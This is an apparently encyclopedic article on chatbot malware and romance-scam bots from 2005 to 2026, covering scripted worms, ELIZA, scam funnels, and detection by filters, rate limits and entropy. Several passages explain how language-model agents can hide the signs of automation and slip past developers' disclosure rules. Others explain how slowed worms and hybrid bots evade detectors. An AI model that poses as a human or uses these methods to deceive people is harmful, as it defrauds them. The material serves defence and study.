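# Chatbot malware and romance-scam bots since 2005, and what they teach about social engineering by language models

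## What conversational malware is and how it works

Conversational malware is malicious software that exchanges messages with a person to get a click, personal data or money. It is one tool of social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring someone into doing something that harms them or the system they use. In 2005 a worm on America Online's instant-messaging network had one prewritten reply for people who doubted its link. By 2026 fraudsters were running dating apps in which a language model played the characters.

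The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives both narrower and wider definitions of social engineering. The narrower sense covers tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password, that helps an attacker get into a computer. The wider sense adds fraud and describes the attacker as working "by associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust". Gaining confidence usually takes an exchange of messages, whereas one convincing email can be enough to steal a password.

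Ordinary spam software sends the same message to a very large number of addresses and never answers replies. Some worms also use chat networks without holding conversations. Datamation described two from the early 2000s. Coolnow took control of a user's MSN Messenger and sent everyone on the contact list nothing but an instruction to visit a web page. Fizzer logged in to chat networks under its own account, but only to receive commands from its author.

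The difference matters because people naturally defend themselves by asking questions. By the time of the 2005 worm, instant-messaging users had started questioning people who sent them links, according to ABC News' *New Virus Marks New Strategy*. A spam program fails that check because it doesn't reply, but the worm described in *AIM Worm Mimics Talking IM Bots* (Naraine, 2005) got past it with one canned line.

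Criminals, dating companies and university researchers have all built programs that pass as human in chat. The dating companies used theirs to sell subscriptions, and the researchers used theirs to find out how many people would respond.

### Three ways to produce a reply

Behind a chat account that answers there is a scripted bot, a human operator, a language model, or some mixture of them.

A scripted bot chooses prewritten replies by timing, by keywords or in a fixed sequence. Here is a complete one, for small talk about gardening:

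```
tomato      ->  Tomatoes love sun. How much does your garden get?
slug        ->  Slugs are the worst. Have you tried copper tape?
rain        ->  We had plenty of rain here too.
?           ->  Good question. What do you think?
(no match)  ->  Tell me more about your garden.
```

The program checks the lines from top to bottom and sends the reply beside the first entry that occurs in the message. Someone who writes that slugs ate the lettuce gets a sympathetic, even useful answer. "I missed my train" gets the line about rain, because "train" contains "rain". A question about the capital of France gets "Good question". The bot stores nothing between messages unless the programmer adds a slot for, say, the person's name, and it cannot improvise. Its typical errors are wrong matches and repetition. A bot that ignores the incoming text and sends its lines on a timer avoids wrong matches,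 but it also fails to respond to direct questions.

A human operator writes or sends the scam messages, with or without software help. Operators often work from templates too. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims whom the syndicates forced to work. One recalled ready-made dialogues the staff only had to copy and paste. Managers also supplied the persona, the invented person that a bot or an operator pretends to be. One survivor had played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a trade the scammers picked because most men would not ask about its details.

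Unlike the gardening bot, an operator can leave the template when the target says something unexpected, and can remember earlier conversations with the help of notes. Another interviewee described having to collect each target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. But an operator may be handling dozens of chats in a foreign language, and several operators may share one persona, so grammatical mistakes and contradictions in the life story are likely.

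A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that composes new replies in context. It doesn't depend on a fixed list of lines, so it can respond to a joke, a change of subject or a switch into Portuguese. It can process only a limited stretch of text at once, called the context window, so other software has to save anything older and feed it back in. Gressel and colleagues worked with two commercial models, since overtaken by newer ones, and listed the signs that give away a model without added software when it poses as a person in a chat: it replies instantly in long, faultless blocks, never writes first, and can't detect that a night has passed since the last message. A model can also state something false as fluently as something true.

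Most of those faults come from the software around the language model, and an agent can fix them. An agent is a language model connected to memory and tools so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. For example, a timer can delay its replies, and a stored summary can supply the previous day's conversation. Developers of commercial models have some control over such uses. They train their models to tell people that they are talking to a machine, which is called AI disclosure, and they can close a scammer's account. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so the developer cannot cut off a scammer by closing an account.

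Real operations mix these methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, which the company named "Date Bait", that very likely ran from Cambodia and targeted Indonesian men. Paid advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent people to Telegram, where human operators using ChatGPT worked alongside automated replies. A "mentor" then pressed the target to pay for a series of "missions". Strictly speaking, only the automated parts were conversational malware, but the target could not tell which parts were automated.

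### ELIZA and the illusion of understanding

A chatbot needs more than five lines of script to hold someone's attention for long, but a somewhat better table of rules can do it, and the evidence for this is sixty years old. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which conversed through a typewriter. The program's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, the kind who hands a patient's statements back as questions.

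ELIZA went beyond simple keyword matching in two respects. Its keywords carried ranks, so that in "I know everybody laughed at me" the program could pass over "I" and work on "everybody". And its replies reused the person's own words. A decomposition rule cut the sentence up around known words, and a reassembly rule built a reply out of the pieces. Take "It seems that you hate me". The decomposition rule is

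(0 YOU 0 ME)

where 0 stands for any number of words. It yields four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

inserts the third part into a stock phrase, and the typewriter prints "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would treat "admire" in exactly the same way. Each decomposition rule had several reassembly rules, and the program cycled through them to put off repeating itself.

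ELIZA kept almost nothing of what people typed. When "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program stored a reworked copy, which it could print later if a message contained no keyword. Weizenbaum wrote that it threw away every other input. In his sample dialogue, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come. Much later she types the single word "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has to do with her boyfriend making her come. The program printed the stored copy because "Bullies" contained no keyword, though the question looks like insight. All the other replies in the dialogue respond only to the line just before them, as Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, so the reader supplies the rest of the continuity.

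ELIZA's role as a therapist encouraged users to read meaning into its replies. When a psychiatrist hears about a boat ride and says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist is ignorant of boats. Weizenbaum called such assumptions the speaker's own contribution to the conversation. He reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. His secretary, who knew it was a program, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (a reading from it is avdi.codes, *012 Computer Power and Human Reason*, 2023), he recalled being startled at how quickly and deeply people became involved. By then he had concluded that brief exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The tendency to credit a program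 with understanding later became known as the ELIZA effect.

All this is testimony from one observer, who gave no count of the people taken in. Weizenbaum also told new users to imagine a problem they might bring to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role, and he noted that the replies quickly deteriorated when they stepped out of it. The story people usually retell, about the secretary, shows that someone can want privacy with a machine even when she knows it is a machine, so it is not an example of deception. A romance scammer using a bot normally also needs the target to believe the bot is a person.

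The 1966 ELIZA script that subjects took for a person needed very little machinery. *Inventing ELIZA* (Berry, Ciston and colleagues, 2025) objects to the popular picture of ELIZA as a mere pattern-matcher and argues that it was a sophisticated platform, with some justification, since by 1967 Weizenbaum had a rewritten version that stored facts and did arithmetic.

DOCTOR kept a conversation going by hiding its misunderstandings. Weizenbaum thought a useful program should reveal them so that the person could correct them. When asked for the area of a ball, the rewritten version first checked whether to treat the ball as a circle or a sphere. A scammer has no use for this change, because conversational malware depends on hiding its misunderstandings from the victim.

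### Contact, trust, extraction

A long scam has three stages. In the contact stage, scammers find a target and get a reply. In the trust stage they build a relationship, and in the extraction stage they take money or data. Gressel and colleagues call the stages Hook, Line and Sinker, and OpenAI calls them ping, zing and sting.

The two sets of names do not match exactly. OpenAI's "zing" is any strong emotion that makes a target easier to manipulate, including greed or alarm over an unpaid bill, and it can arrive in the same message as the first contact. Gressel and colleagues studied romance-baiting, a scam that builds a relationship with the target and then steers them into a fake investment. It is also commonly called pig butchering, a name they avoid because it dehumanises the victims. Their "Line" stage consists of weeks or months of daily messages. The stages of this scam are so distinct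 that different people handle them. Junior staff make contact and build trust, then pass the target to senior staff for the extraction. The 2005 worm fit all three stages into a couple of lines of chat.

People drop out at every stage, and scammers borrow the word that sales departments use for this, a funnel:

victims = targets contacted × share who reply × share who trust × share who comply

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operation contacts 100,000 people. If 2% reply, 2,000 conversations begin. If 10% of those people come to trust the persona, and a quarter of those 200 do what it asks, the operation has 50 victims, or one for every 2,000 people contacted.

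Doubling any one of the three shares doubles the number of victims, but some stages take much more work than others. Sending another 100,000 first messages takes little work, while somebody or something has to keep up 2,000 conversations, most of which lead nowhere. Human operators therefore screen hard at the start and drop people who have little money, answer rarely or keep expressing doubts. A program that can hold a conversation saves the most labour by keeping up these exchanges. Good conversation cannot make up for a bad mailing list, though. OpenAI judged that the way a scam reaches its targets plays a significant part in its success, however much or little AI it uses.

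The last factor, the compliance rate, is the share of targets who do what the bot or operator asks. It is easy to misread because it depends on who counts as a target. In the invented example, it is 25% of those who trusted the persona, 2.5% of those who replied and 0.05% of those contacted. An experiment that recruits volunteers to chat skips the first step of the funnel, so its compliance rate doesn't measure how many strangers would have answered a cold message.

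### Seven cases and their evidence

The best-documented cases since 2005 rest on different kinds of evidence. A security vendor's warning shows that a program existed and how it behaved, but seldom how many people it fooled, and the vendor sells protection against such programs. Experiments and measurements give actual rates, but only for the people and platform studied. Court records show what a regulator alleged or a company conceded. An AI company's report covers only what the company could see on its own service. For Date Bait, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers had typed, and it could not confirm how much money they took.

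- 2005, an instant-messaging worm: a click on a malicious link. Vendor warning, from the security company IMlogic.
- 2007, flirting bots in chat rooms: personal details and clicks. Vendor warning.
- 2009–2011, researchers' bots on social networks: clicks, accepted friend requests and the profile data behind them. Experiments and measurements.
- 2015–2016, when the evidence on the dating site Ashley Madison came out: payment from men who wanted to answer fake profiles. Leaked company files and court records.
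- 2022–2025, romance-scam compounds: deposits on fake investment platforms. Interviews with insiders and victims, and company reports.
- 2025, a seven-day test of a language model against human operators: installation of a harmless app. Experiment.
- 2026, a network of dating apps run on language models: users' money. Company report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

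## The instant-messaging worm that answered back, 2005

In the first week of December 2005, IMlogic, which sold security software for instant messaging, published details of IM.Myspace04.AIM, a worm that spread on AOL Instant Messenger. According to HITB's *New IM worm chats with intended victims* (2005), which relayed IMlogic's warning, a user received the message "lol thats cool" from someone on their contact list, with a link to a file called clarissa17.pif. Anyone who wrote back, perhaps to ask whether the file was a virus, got the reply "lol no its not its a virus".

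Other accounts order the lines differently. *Backdoor.Win32.IRCBot.kj*, by the antivirus company F-Secure, describes a worm that sent the link first and then answered every incoming message with one of the two lines. *Security firm detects IM bot that chats with you* (Gohring, 2005) also lists both lines as replies. If F-Secure's description is right, the program never checked what the target had asked, so a friend who wrote "are you coming tonight?" could have received an assurance about viruses. The denial also had no punctuation, so it can be read as an admission that the file is a virus.

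Windows runs a .pif file as a program. According to BetaNews' *New AIM Worm 'Talks' to Victims*, this one disabled antivirus software, altered system files and installed a backdoor, which lets an attacker control the computer remotely. It then sent the link to everyone on the new victim's buddy list and hid those messages from the victim. Gohring reported on 7 December that IMlogic had so far only seen the worm spread. An IMlogic director suggested that a first version might be a trial run for a more harmful variant.

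The outbreak was probably small. AOL told Gohring that its staff had not yet seen the worm on the network, BetaNews described it as "not widespread", and within about a week ABC News reported that it had been dealt with.

### Why one fixed reply could work

An AOL spokeswoman told ABC News that the company continually warned users never to click a link in an instant message without asking the sender what it was and why they had sent it. This advice worked against worms that never replied, but it made any answer look like evidence of a person, and IM.Myspace04.AIM answered automatically.

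The question went back to the account the worm controlled, so a reply showed only that something at the other end could send text. A phone call to the friend would have exposed the worm. In the same ABC News report, a security manager at Symantec did recommend calling, but for suspicious emails from a bank.

Nobody has published a reliable count of infections caused by the worm's reply. IMlogic said that simulating a live user could raise infection rates, but it did not measure the effect. Doing so would have required comparing the worm with an otherwise identical one that did not reply.

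Even a small effect could have mattered, though, because a worm's growth compounds. Yan, Xiao and Eidenbenz (2008), in *Catching Instant Messaging Worms with Change-Point Detection Techniques*, model the average number of new infections from each infected computer as

new infections = online contacts × share who accept the link or file × share with vulnerable computers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a victim has 20 contacts online, a quarter of them click, and half the computers are vulnerable. Each infection then leads to 2.5 more, and the fifth round adds about 98 infections. If a canned denial wins over a few doubters and lifts the share who click from 25% to 30%, each infection leads to 3 more and the fifth round adds 243. (Friends share contacts, so real numbers would be lower in both cases.)

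### Earlier worms and their lures

In 2001 a worm called Choke waited on MSN Messenger, Microsoft's chat service, until a contact wrote to the infected user. As FortiGuard's *W32/Choke.A* describes, it then answered with a fixed line about a game and attached a copy of itself. IMlogic therefore overstated the 2005 worm's novelty by presenting it as the first sign that malware writers were taking up interactive bots, although Choke's reply did nothing to settle doubts about a link.

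Between Choke and IM.Myspace04.AIM, most worm writers concentrated on the link. Securelist's *Death of the IM-Worm?*, a history from the antivirus company Kaspersky, begins with links to .pif and .scr files, which Windows runs as programs. The .pif worms caused much bigger outbreaks, almost certainly because people misread the ending as .gif, a picture format. As users became warier, the worm writers added a line of text beside the link.

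In April 2005 a variant of a worm family called Kelvir sent a link that appeared to lead to a picture gallery and ended with the recipient's own email address. The address made the message look personal. Securelist's *Kelvir changes its approach* points out that clicking the link also sent the address to the attackers' server, which gave them a target for spam even if the person then refused to run the file. A later Kelvir variant made small talk from set phrases before it sent the link. Securelist gives no date for that variant, so it may have done this before IM.Myspace04.AIM did.

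Evers (2005) reported in *IM worm speaks your language* that, by August, a version of Kelvir checked the Windows language setting on the infected computer and sent its message in the matching language, out of ten. This method relies on people chatting mostly with friends who share their language, and it needs no information about the recipient.

AIM also let worm writers display one web address in a message while linking to another. *Gpic Worm Hits AIM* (Wagner, 2005) describes a June worm whose link appeared to lead to a Google picture site. *New AIM worm*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, describes another that sent what looked like an AOL greeting card during the Christmas season. The clarissa17.pif lure was old-fashioned compared with these, but the denial that followed it was new.

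### Blocking links at the server

Information Security News reported that Microsoft still regarded the user as the first line of defence after Choke. By 2005 the company was also filtering messages on its own servers, where an infected computer could not switch the filter off. The server compared each message with a list of text patterns and discarded any message that contained one of them. Mann (2007), in *MSN dropping suspicious messages*, found that messages containing ".pif", ".scr", "download.php" or "gallery.php" never arrived. A filter like this would have removed the link to clarissa17.pif, leaving nothing for the worm's denial to refer to.

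But simple patterns are easy to get wrong. Securelist's *Do you like photos?* reports that two MSN worms reached "epidemic levels" despite Microsoft's block on .pif, because the filter was case-sensitive and the criminals had written .PIF. Patterns can also be too broad. Errata Security's *MSN messenger built-in AV* (2007) printed a block list that included ordinary file names such as "images.zip" and "pics.zip". A reader commented that Microsoft had blocked every link containing "gallery.php" for a long time, probably years, which annoyed people with real galleries to share.

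### Limiting messages to new contacts

A rate limit can slow a worm that nobody has identified yet, because most people chat with a few contacts at a time, while a typical worm messages the whole list at once. *On Instant Messaging Worms, Analysis and Countermeasures* (Mannan and van Oorschot, 2005) explains an earlier design by Williamson and Parry. The server keeps a list of the last few contacts a user has written to, for example five, and messages to them pass freely. A message to anyone else also goes through, but it adds an entry to a queue, which the server clears at a fixed rate, such as one entry a day. Once the queue exceeds a set length, such as two entries, the server blocks further messages to new contacts and asks the user to confirm them. A worm writing to 50 people would get only a few messages out.

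Williamson and Parry tested the idea on 72 days of records from Hewlett-Packard. With five remembered contacts, fewer than 10% of most users' messages entered the queue. Mannan and van Oorschot doubted that this would hold for the public. The Hewlett-Packard users averaged fewer than 2.5 messages a day, and one new contact a day is a harsh limit for anyone who chats a lot. They also worried that a worm could confirm its own messages, or wait a few hours to learn which contacts the user normally wrote to.

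They proposed limiting only file transfers and messages with links, or making the sender of either solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is easy for people and hard for programs. To see how often this would bother users, they analysed three and a half years of statistics from the Eyeball Chat service. The average online user sent 334 text messages a day but only 1.84 files, which is decent evidence that users would tolerate a limit on files. They had no such figures for links, which IM.Myspace04.AIM used to spread, and they did not test either proposal against a worm.

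Their limit would also not have affected the canned denial, which contained no link. I think that is the right design, because the denial does harm only if a link has already arrived.

### Detecting a sudden change

Change-point detection watches the whole network for a moment when normal traffic shifts. Yan and colleagues designed two detectors. The first counts file requests, or messages with links, in each five-minute window and divides by the number of people online. Call the result X. The detector then updates a running score:

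new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + X − allowance)

In the experiments, the allowance was four times the normal value of X, and the alarm went off when the score passed nine times the normal value. Suppose X is normally 0.01, so the allowance is 0.04 and the alarm level is 0.09. In a quiet window the score stays at zero. If a worm pushes X up to 0.10, the score rises to 0.06 after one five-minute window and 0.12 after two, so a single busy window would not set off the alarm, but a second in a row would.

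To test this, they used ten weeks of MSN records from 193 users in a large company and simulated worms that spread by sending files. They ran 160 simulations, varying the share of people who accepted the file and the share of vulnerable computers. The detector gave no false alarms in a test without a worm. It missed eight of the 160 outbreaks, all of which had infected only one or two machines. Detection mostly took one to three windows, or up to 15 minutes, which was still slow for the fastest worms. When every computer was vulnerable, 15% to 20% of the company's computers were already infected by the time of the alarm.

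An attacker who knows about the first detector can evade it by slowing the worm down. The simulated worm escaped detection in 149 of 160 runs when it was limited to three attempts every five minutes across the whole network. The second detector is therefore based on who is writing to whom rather than on volume. An earlier study found that AIM users chatted with an average of only 1.9 contacts a month, about 7% of their buddy lists, so a worm that picks contacts at random will mostly pick people the user rarely talks to.

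For each request, the second detector computes −ln(p), where p is the share of the sender's past messages that went to that recipient. A friend who gets half of the sender's messages contributes 0.7. A contact who has never had a message contributes about 21, because the detector sets a minimum value of p to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The detector averages these numbers in each window and applies the same kind of running score. It caught the slow worm in all 160 runs, after 80 minutes on average.

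These results are encouraging, but the test conditions favored the detectors. Yan and colleagues had to generate an artificial contact network outside the company, and they took the normal rate of file transfers from Mannan and van Oorschot. The slow worm also chose its targets at random. A worm that waited for a real conversation and joined in would look much more normal to the second detector, and Yan and colleagues were still working on a way to catch it.

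### Why messaging worms declined

In a history written after January 2006, Kaspersky predicted that worms built only to spread by instant messaging would continue to die out. It attributed this to criminals making messaging one feature of larger programs, which spread only on command. A small, controlled spread attracts less attention from antivirus companies and the police. This explanation is an expert's interpretation of the malware reaching one company, and it implies that some of the decline came from how programs were classified, as F-Secure had listed IM.Myspace04.AIM itself as a backdoor.

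Securelist also inferred from the new lures that users had become more careful. The evidence for lasting caution is weak, because a much larger wave of worms arrived in 2010. Moore and Clayton (2015), in *Which Malware Lures Work Best?*, tracked that wave through the criminals' control channels and web server logs. The first worm, Yimfoca, held no conversation. It sent the word "foto" and a link containing the recipient's address, much as Kelvir had done five years before. Over two years, more than 14 million people clicked on links from Yimfoca and its successors, most within seconds of the message being sent. In one ten-hour snapshot, about 95% of those who downloaded the file infected their computers despite a warning from Windows.

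So a messaging worm did not need to answer questions to succeed on a huge scale. The logs can't be used to estimate how many more people a reply would have caught, because they leave out everyone who ignored the link or wrote back to ask about it.

There is better evidence that technical defences worked. In May 2010 Yahoo began discarding messages with links that had suddenly become widespread. According to Moore and Clayton, this almost entirely stopped Yimfoca from spreading to Yahoo's users, while it kept spreading on Microsoft's connected network. This was close to a natural experiment, because the same worm was on both networks and only Yahoo had the new filter. In June defenders suspended all the domain names built into the worm and, within about an hour, shut down its four control servers, which stopped the worm immediately.

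Its successors switched to a new shortened link about every 13 minutes, which made Yahoo's filter for repeated links much less effective. Defenders organised another round of shutdowns in June 2011, and the worms that followed had much less impact. People were also moving from older chat services to social networks, but that cannot fully explain the decline, because the later worms also spread through Facebook messages.

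## Flirting bots in chat rooms, 2007

The 2005 worm exploited trust between friends. In December 2007, a Russian website was advertising CyberLover, a program that would approach strangers and flirt with them to win their trust.

### What the seller promised and what PC Tools warned of

According to Reuters' *Russian Bot Stalks Chat-Room Women* (2007), the site promised that within half an hour the program would introduce its owner to women, swap photos with them and perhaps get a phone number. It could supposedly chat up ten women at once, and the site claimed that none had yet noticed she was talking to a program. Customers could also set it to attract men instead, steer people to a website or persuade them to top up a mobile phone's credit. Sales would begin around 15 February, in Russian only.

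PC Tools, an Australian security company, warned that identity thieves could use the same software. *Cyber lovers warned beware of flirtatious robots* (2007) has the fullest list of features from that warning. The owner picked a persona, from "romantic lover" to "sexual predator", and set up "dialogue scenarios" of prepared questions and topics. The program recognised people's responses and adjusted its own. It compiled a report on each person, which could include a name, contact details and photos, and sent it to a remote address. It could also invite people to a "personal" website, which might infect their computers. By this description, CyberLover was a scripted bot that collected personal details as it chatted.

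The most repeated figure, ten new relationships in 30 minutes, came from the seller. PC Tools' announcement, as printed in InformationWeek's *Beware of 'Flirting Robots'*, credited it to the program's creators. But Fried (2007), in *Warning sounded over 'flirting robots'*, attributed it to PC Tools, which made an advertising claim look like a test result. Another of the seller's sites claimed 10 to 20 people, according to Naughton (2007) in *Russian virus could infect the world*. Other claims became stronger as the story spread. The "personal" website went from possibly being a fake page to "usually" being one in iTnews' *Online love seekers warned of flirt-bots*, and Mail & Guardian's *Flirty computer program raises ID theft fears* (2007) reported that criminals were already using the program. PC Tools had learned of CyberLover only that week, by monitoring places where people talk about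 malware. Its vice president Mike Greene told Fried that the company had no exact statistics and that he thought it was "early on".

An employee of the seller who gave his name as Alexander told Reuters by email that the program talked with people, did no hacking and could obtain only what they were willing to tell it. He conceded that a leak was possible if people told secrets to someone they had known for five minutes. This defence is weak because people would be confiding in a person who did not exist. The seller's other business also weakens it. Loose Wire Blog's *More on Veronica and Fake Flirting* (2007) traced CyberLover's domain to the same registrant as Botmaster, which sold a $450 program for spamming forums and blogs.

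None of these reports names anyone who lost data or money to CyberLover. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General warned consumers about it, but based the warning on press articles such as the one from Reuters. *Devious Chatbots* (Pan, Fung and Wong, 2009), a survey of malware that talks to its targets, also relied on press reports for CyberLover. The most direct evidence is a screenshot that, according to Gizmodo's *The Sluttiest Bot*, shows a chart of the people the bot was flirting with and drop-down menus for the style of flirting. So the program very probably existed, but nobody outside the company published a test of how well it conversed.

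The bot might not have needed to converse very well. iTWire's *Flirty bot passes for human* (2007) pointed out that people in chat rooms assume they are talking to a person until something suggests otherwise. Fooling them is much easier than passing Alan Turing's test, in which a judge is trying to tell a machine from a human. Sceptics quoted by iTnews still expected the bot to give itself away once the talk left romance or went on for long.

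### Fourteen types of bot on Yahoo! chat

The evidence about other chat-room bots from the same year is far better. Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues (2008), in *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat*, recorded public rooms on Yahoo! chat in August and November 2007. They collected 1,440 hours of logs from 21 rooms, with about 343,000 messages from people and 87,000 from bots. They spent some 100 hours reading the logs and labelling each user as human, bot or ambiguous. They identified bots by repeated phrases, links to spam or malware, and a lack of sensible replies.

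They found 14 types, which they sorted into four groups:

- Periodic bots posted on a fixed timer, roughly every 40, 105 or 160 seconds.
- Random bots varied the delay. Some chose between 40, 64 and 88 seconds, and others used any value from 45 to 125.
- Responder bots waited for a trigger in somebody else's message. A question mark, for example, could set off a vague compliment on the question, followed by a link.
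- Replay bots used a timer, but mixed their own messages with lines that people had written elsewhere on the same topic.

The researchers also obtained the configuration file of a typical responder bot. The bot's owner could set a typing speed, so that longer replies took longer to appear, and could give each reply a probability, so that the same trigger did not always produce the same answer.

Bots disguised their text as well as their timing. Some added random letters to each message. Others filled a template with a greeting, an introduction and an invitation to look at a website, each chosen from a set of interchangeable phrases. Ten phrases for each part yield 1,000 different messages. Some bots sent very short messages or split long ones to get past filters that checked messages one at a time. Replay bots got past the same filters by repeating sentences that people had written, which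 a filter should not block.

Most of the bots tried to get clicks, and affiliate programs paid the operator for each one. The bots either posted a link in the room or persuaded people to open a user profile that contained one. The logs also contained 35 instances of a worm. The 12 in August sent out their malicious links, but Yahoo! removed the links from the messages of the 23 in November.

### A CAPTCHA at the door

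In late August 2007, Yahoo! began requiring everyone to solve a CAPTCHA before entering a chat room. Bots became scarce in September, but the decline can't be attributed to the CAPTCHA alone. Yahoo! changed its chat protocol at the same time, which locked out most chat programs made by other companies, and technical problems made the rooms unstable for about two weeks. By early October the bots were back, and they sometimes outnumbered the people in a room.

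People most likely solved the CAPTCHAs for the bots. This would have taken little work, because Yahoo! required a solution only on entry and let a session last up to three hours, so a bot posting every 40 seconds could send 270 messages per CAPTCHA. Mannan and van Oorschot proposed requiring a CAPTCHA for every link or file sent by instant message, which would have forced the operator to get one solved for each link.

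### Catching bots by their regularity

Gianvecchio and colleagues built two detectors. The first ignores what users write and measures how regular they are, using entropy, a measure of unpredictability. To calculate the entropy of a user's timing, sort the gaps between messages into bins and let p be the share of gaps in each bin. Then

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where Σ means adding up the results for all the bins, leaving out empty ones. H comes out in bits. It is zero when every gap falls into one bin, and highest when the gaps spread evenly over all of them.

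Suppose that a bot leaves gaps of 40, 41, 40, 39, 40, 42, 40 and 41 seconds between its messages, and a person leaves gaps of 8, 95, 3, 35, 12, 240, 50 and 20 seconds. With four bins, the counts are:

```
           under 10 s   10–30 s   30–60 s   over 60 s   entropy
bot             0          0         8          0       0 bits
person          2          2         2          2       2 bits
```

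For the person, every p is 1/4 and log₂(1/4) is −2, so each bin contributes half a bit. A random bot that picks 40, 64 or 88 seconds equally often scores in between, at 0.92 bits, because a third of its gaps fall into the third bin and two thirds into the fourth.

Plain entropy doesn't measure the order of the gaps. A bot that alternated between gaps of 5 and 50 seconds would score 1 bit, even though anyone who had seen one gap could predict the next. The researchers therefore added a second measure, conditional entropy, the uncertainty left about the next gap once the previous ones are known. The alternating bot's conditional entropy is zero.

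Conditional entropy has a flaw when data are limited. In a sample of 100 messages, most long sequences of gaps occur only once, and a sequence that occurs once looks perfectly predictable, even if the person behind it is behaving at random. To correct for this, the researchers used

corrected entropy = conditional entropy + share of sequences that occur only once × H

They calculated this for sequences of different lengths and kept the lowest result.

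They applied both measures to the gaps between messages and to the lengths of messages, for four tests in total. For each test, they set the cutoff so that only about 1% of human training samples fell below it. They counted a user as a bot if the user's score on any test fell below its cutoff.

### Catching bots by their words

The second detector is a text classifier of the kind used in email spam filters. It learns from labelled messages which pairs of nearby words are more common in bots' messages than in people's, and combines the evidence using Bayes' theorem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one word pair is 20 times as common in bots' messages and another is 5 times as common. If a message contains both, and bots and people were equally likely to have sent it, the odds that a bot wrote it are 100 to 1, or about 99%. (This treats the two pairs as independent, as such classifiers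 usually do.)

The researchers trained both detectors on the first half of each log and tested them on the second half. The table shows how many bot samples three of the tests caught. "Gaps" is the plain entropy of the timing, "lengths" is the corrected entropy of the message lengths, and "text" is the text classifier trained only on hand-labelled messages from August.

| Samples | Total | Gaps | Lengths | Text |
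|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic bots, August | 121 | 121 | 77 | 121 |
| Random bots, August | 68 | 68 | 8 | 68 |
| Responder bots, August | 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Periodic bots, November | 51 | 51 | 51 | 14 |
| Random bots, November | 109 | 109 | 6 | 104 |
| Replay bots, November | 40 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| People wrongly flagged | 1,713 | 7 | 11 | 0 |

Together, the four entropy tests detected all 419 bot samples and wrongly flagged 17 of the 1,713 human ones, or 1%. Each of the two more advanced groups of bots hid only one of its regularities. Responder bots had human timing because human messages triggered them, but they built their replies from templates, which made them detectable by message length. Replay bots copied human messages, so their message lengths looked human, but they still posted on a timer.

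The entropy detector needs training only on people, so it can catch a bot that nobody has seen before. If an operator writes a completely new script but keeps the old timer, the bot will still fall below the cutoff. The text classifier needs training on similar wording. Operators replaced many of their bots between August and November, and new bots sent 62% of the periodic bots' messages in November. Without retraining, the text classifier missed most of the periodic bots and nearly all the replay bots.

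The text classifier detects bots faster than the entropy detector when their wording resembles its training data. It classified samples of 25 messages, while the entropy detector used 100 because it needs many gaps between messages to determine whether their timing is regular. If a bot posts every 40 seconds, collecting a sample takes about 17 minutes for the classifier and 67 minutes for the entropy detector.

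The researchers combined the strengths of both methods by training the text classifier on messages that the entropy detector had labelled. The classifier then caught every bot sample from both months and wrongly flagged only one human sample. It did better than the entropy detector because the people whom that detector had mistaken for bots shared no particular wording, so the classifier learned almost nothing from their messages.

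These results are excellent, but the test was somewhat easier than real use. The detectors had already encountered many of the bots from the second half of a log in its first half. The researchers had also treated repeated phrases as a sign of a bot when they labelled the logs, and repeated phrases are what a text classifier detects. Any bot that fooled the readers would have been labelled as a person. A 1% error rate is also high for a large service, where it would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million people tested.

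### How often people answered

*Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* (Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues, 2011), a longer version of the study, measured how often people replied to the bots. It counted messages addressed to a bot as replies, except those from other bots and those telling it to shut up. Periodic bots got 0.24 replies per 100 messages they sent, random bots 0.72 and responder bots 1.31.

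Replay bots did worst of all, even though they repeated lines that people had written. The lines were sometimes nonsense in context, and some came from other bots, so people in the rooms spotted the trick very easily, and most ignored these bots. The length tests, however, missed them completely.

The researchers also logged 64 hours of a newer responder bot in October 2008. Its developer had written over 11,000 rules, where most earlier bots had fewer than 100, and had prepared answers on topics specific to certain rooms, such as "evolution" in a room about religion. This bot got 9.57 replies per 100 messages. If each person is counted only once, the figure drops to 2.93, so people who replied tended to keep talking.

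This is the best available check on the kind of claim that CyberLover's seller made. A large, well-written script could draw people into extended conversations, but about nine in ten of the bot's messages got no direct reply. The true reply rates were probably a bit higher, because some people reply without using the other user's name. Getting a reply in a busy room is also much easier than getting a phone number, and the researchers did not measure how many people clicked.

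Finally, the researchers simulated a bot that did not yet exist by combining the replay bots' messages with the responder bots' timing. This hybrid passed every test of message length, and the entropy detector caught only 13% of the samples. Those detections were still enough to train the text classifier, which then identified 83% of the hybrids when given 25 messages from each, and up to 100% when given 100. This worked only because the hybrids repeated text.

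### Four months of letters from "Ivana"

A person on a dating site cannot compare hundreds of accounts and has to judge from a single correspondence whether the other party is a program. In 2007 the psychologist Robert Epstein published a description of how he had mistaken a chatbot for a person for almost four months. Few people had more relevant experience, since in the early 1990s he had directed the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell programs from people.

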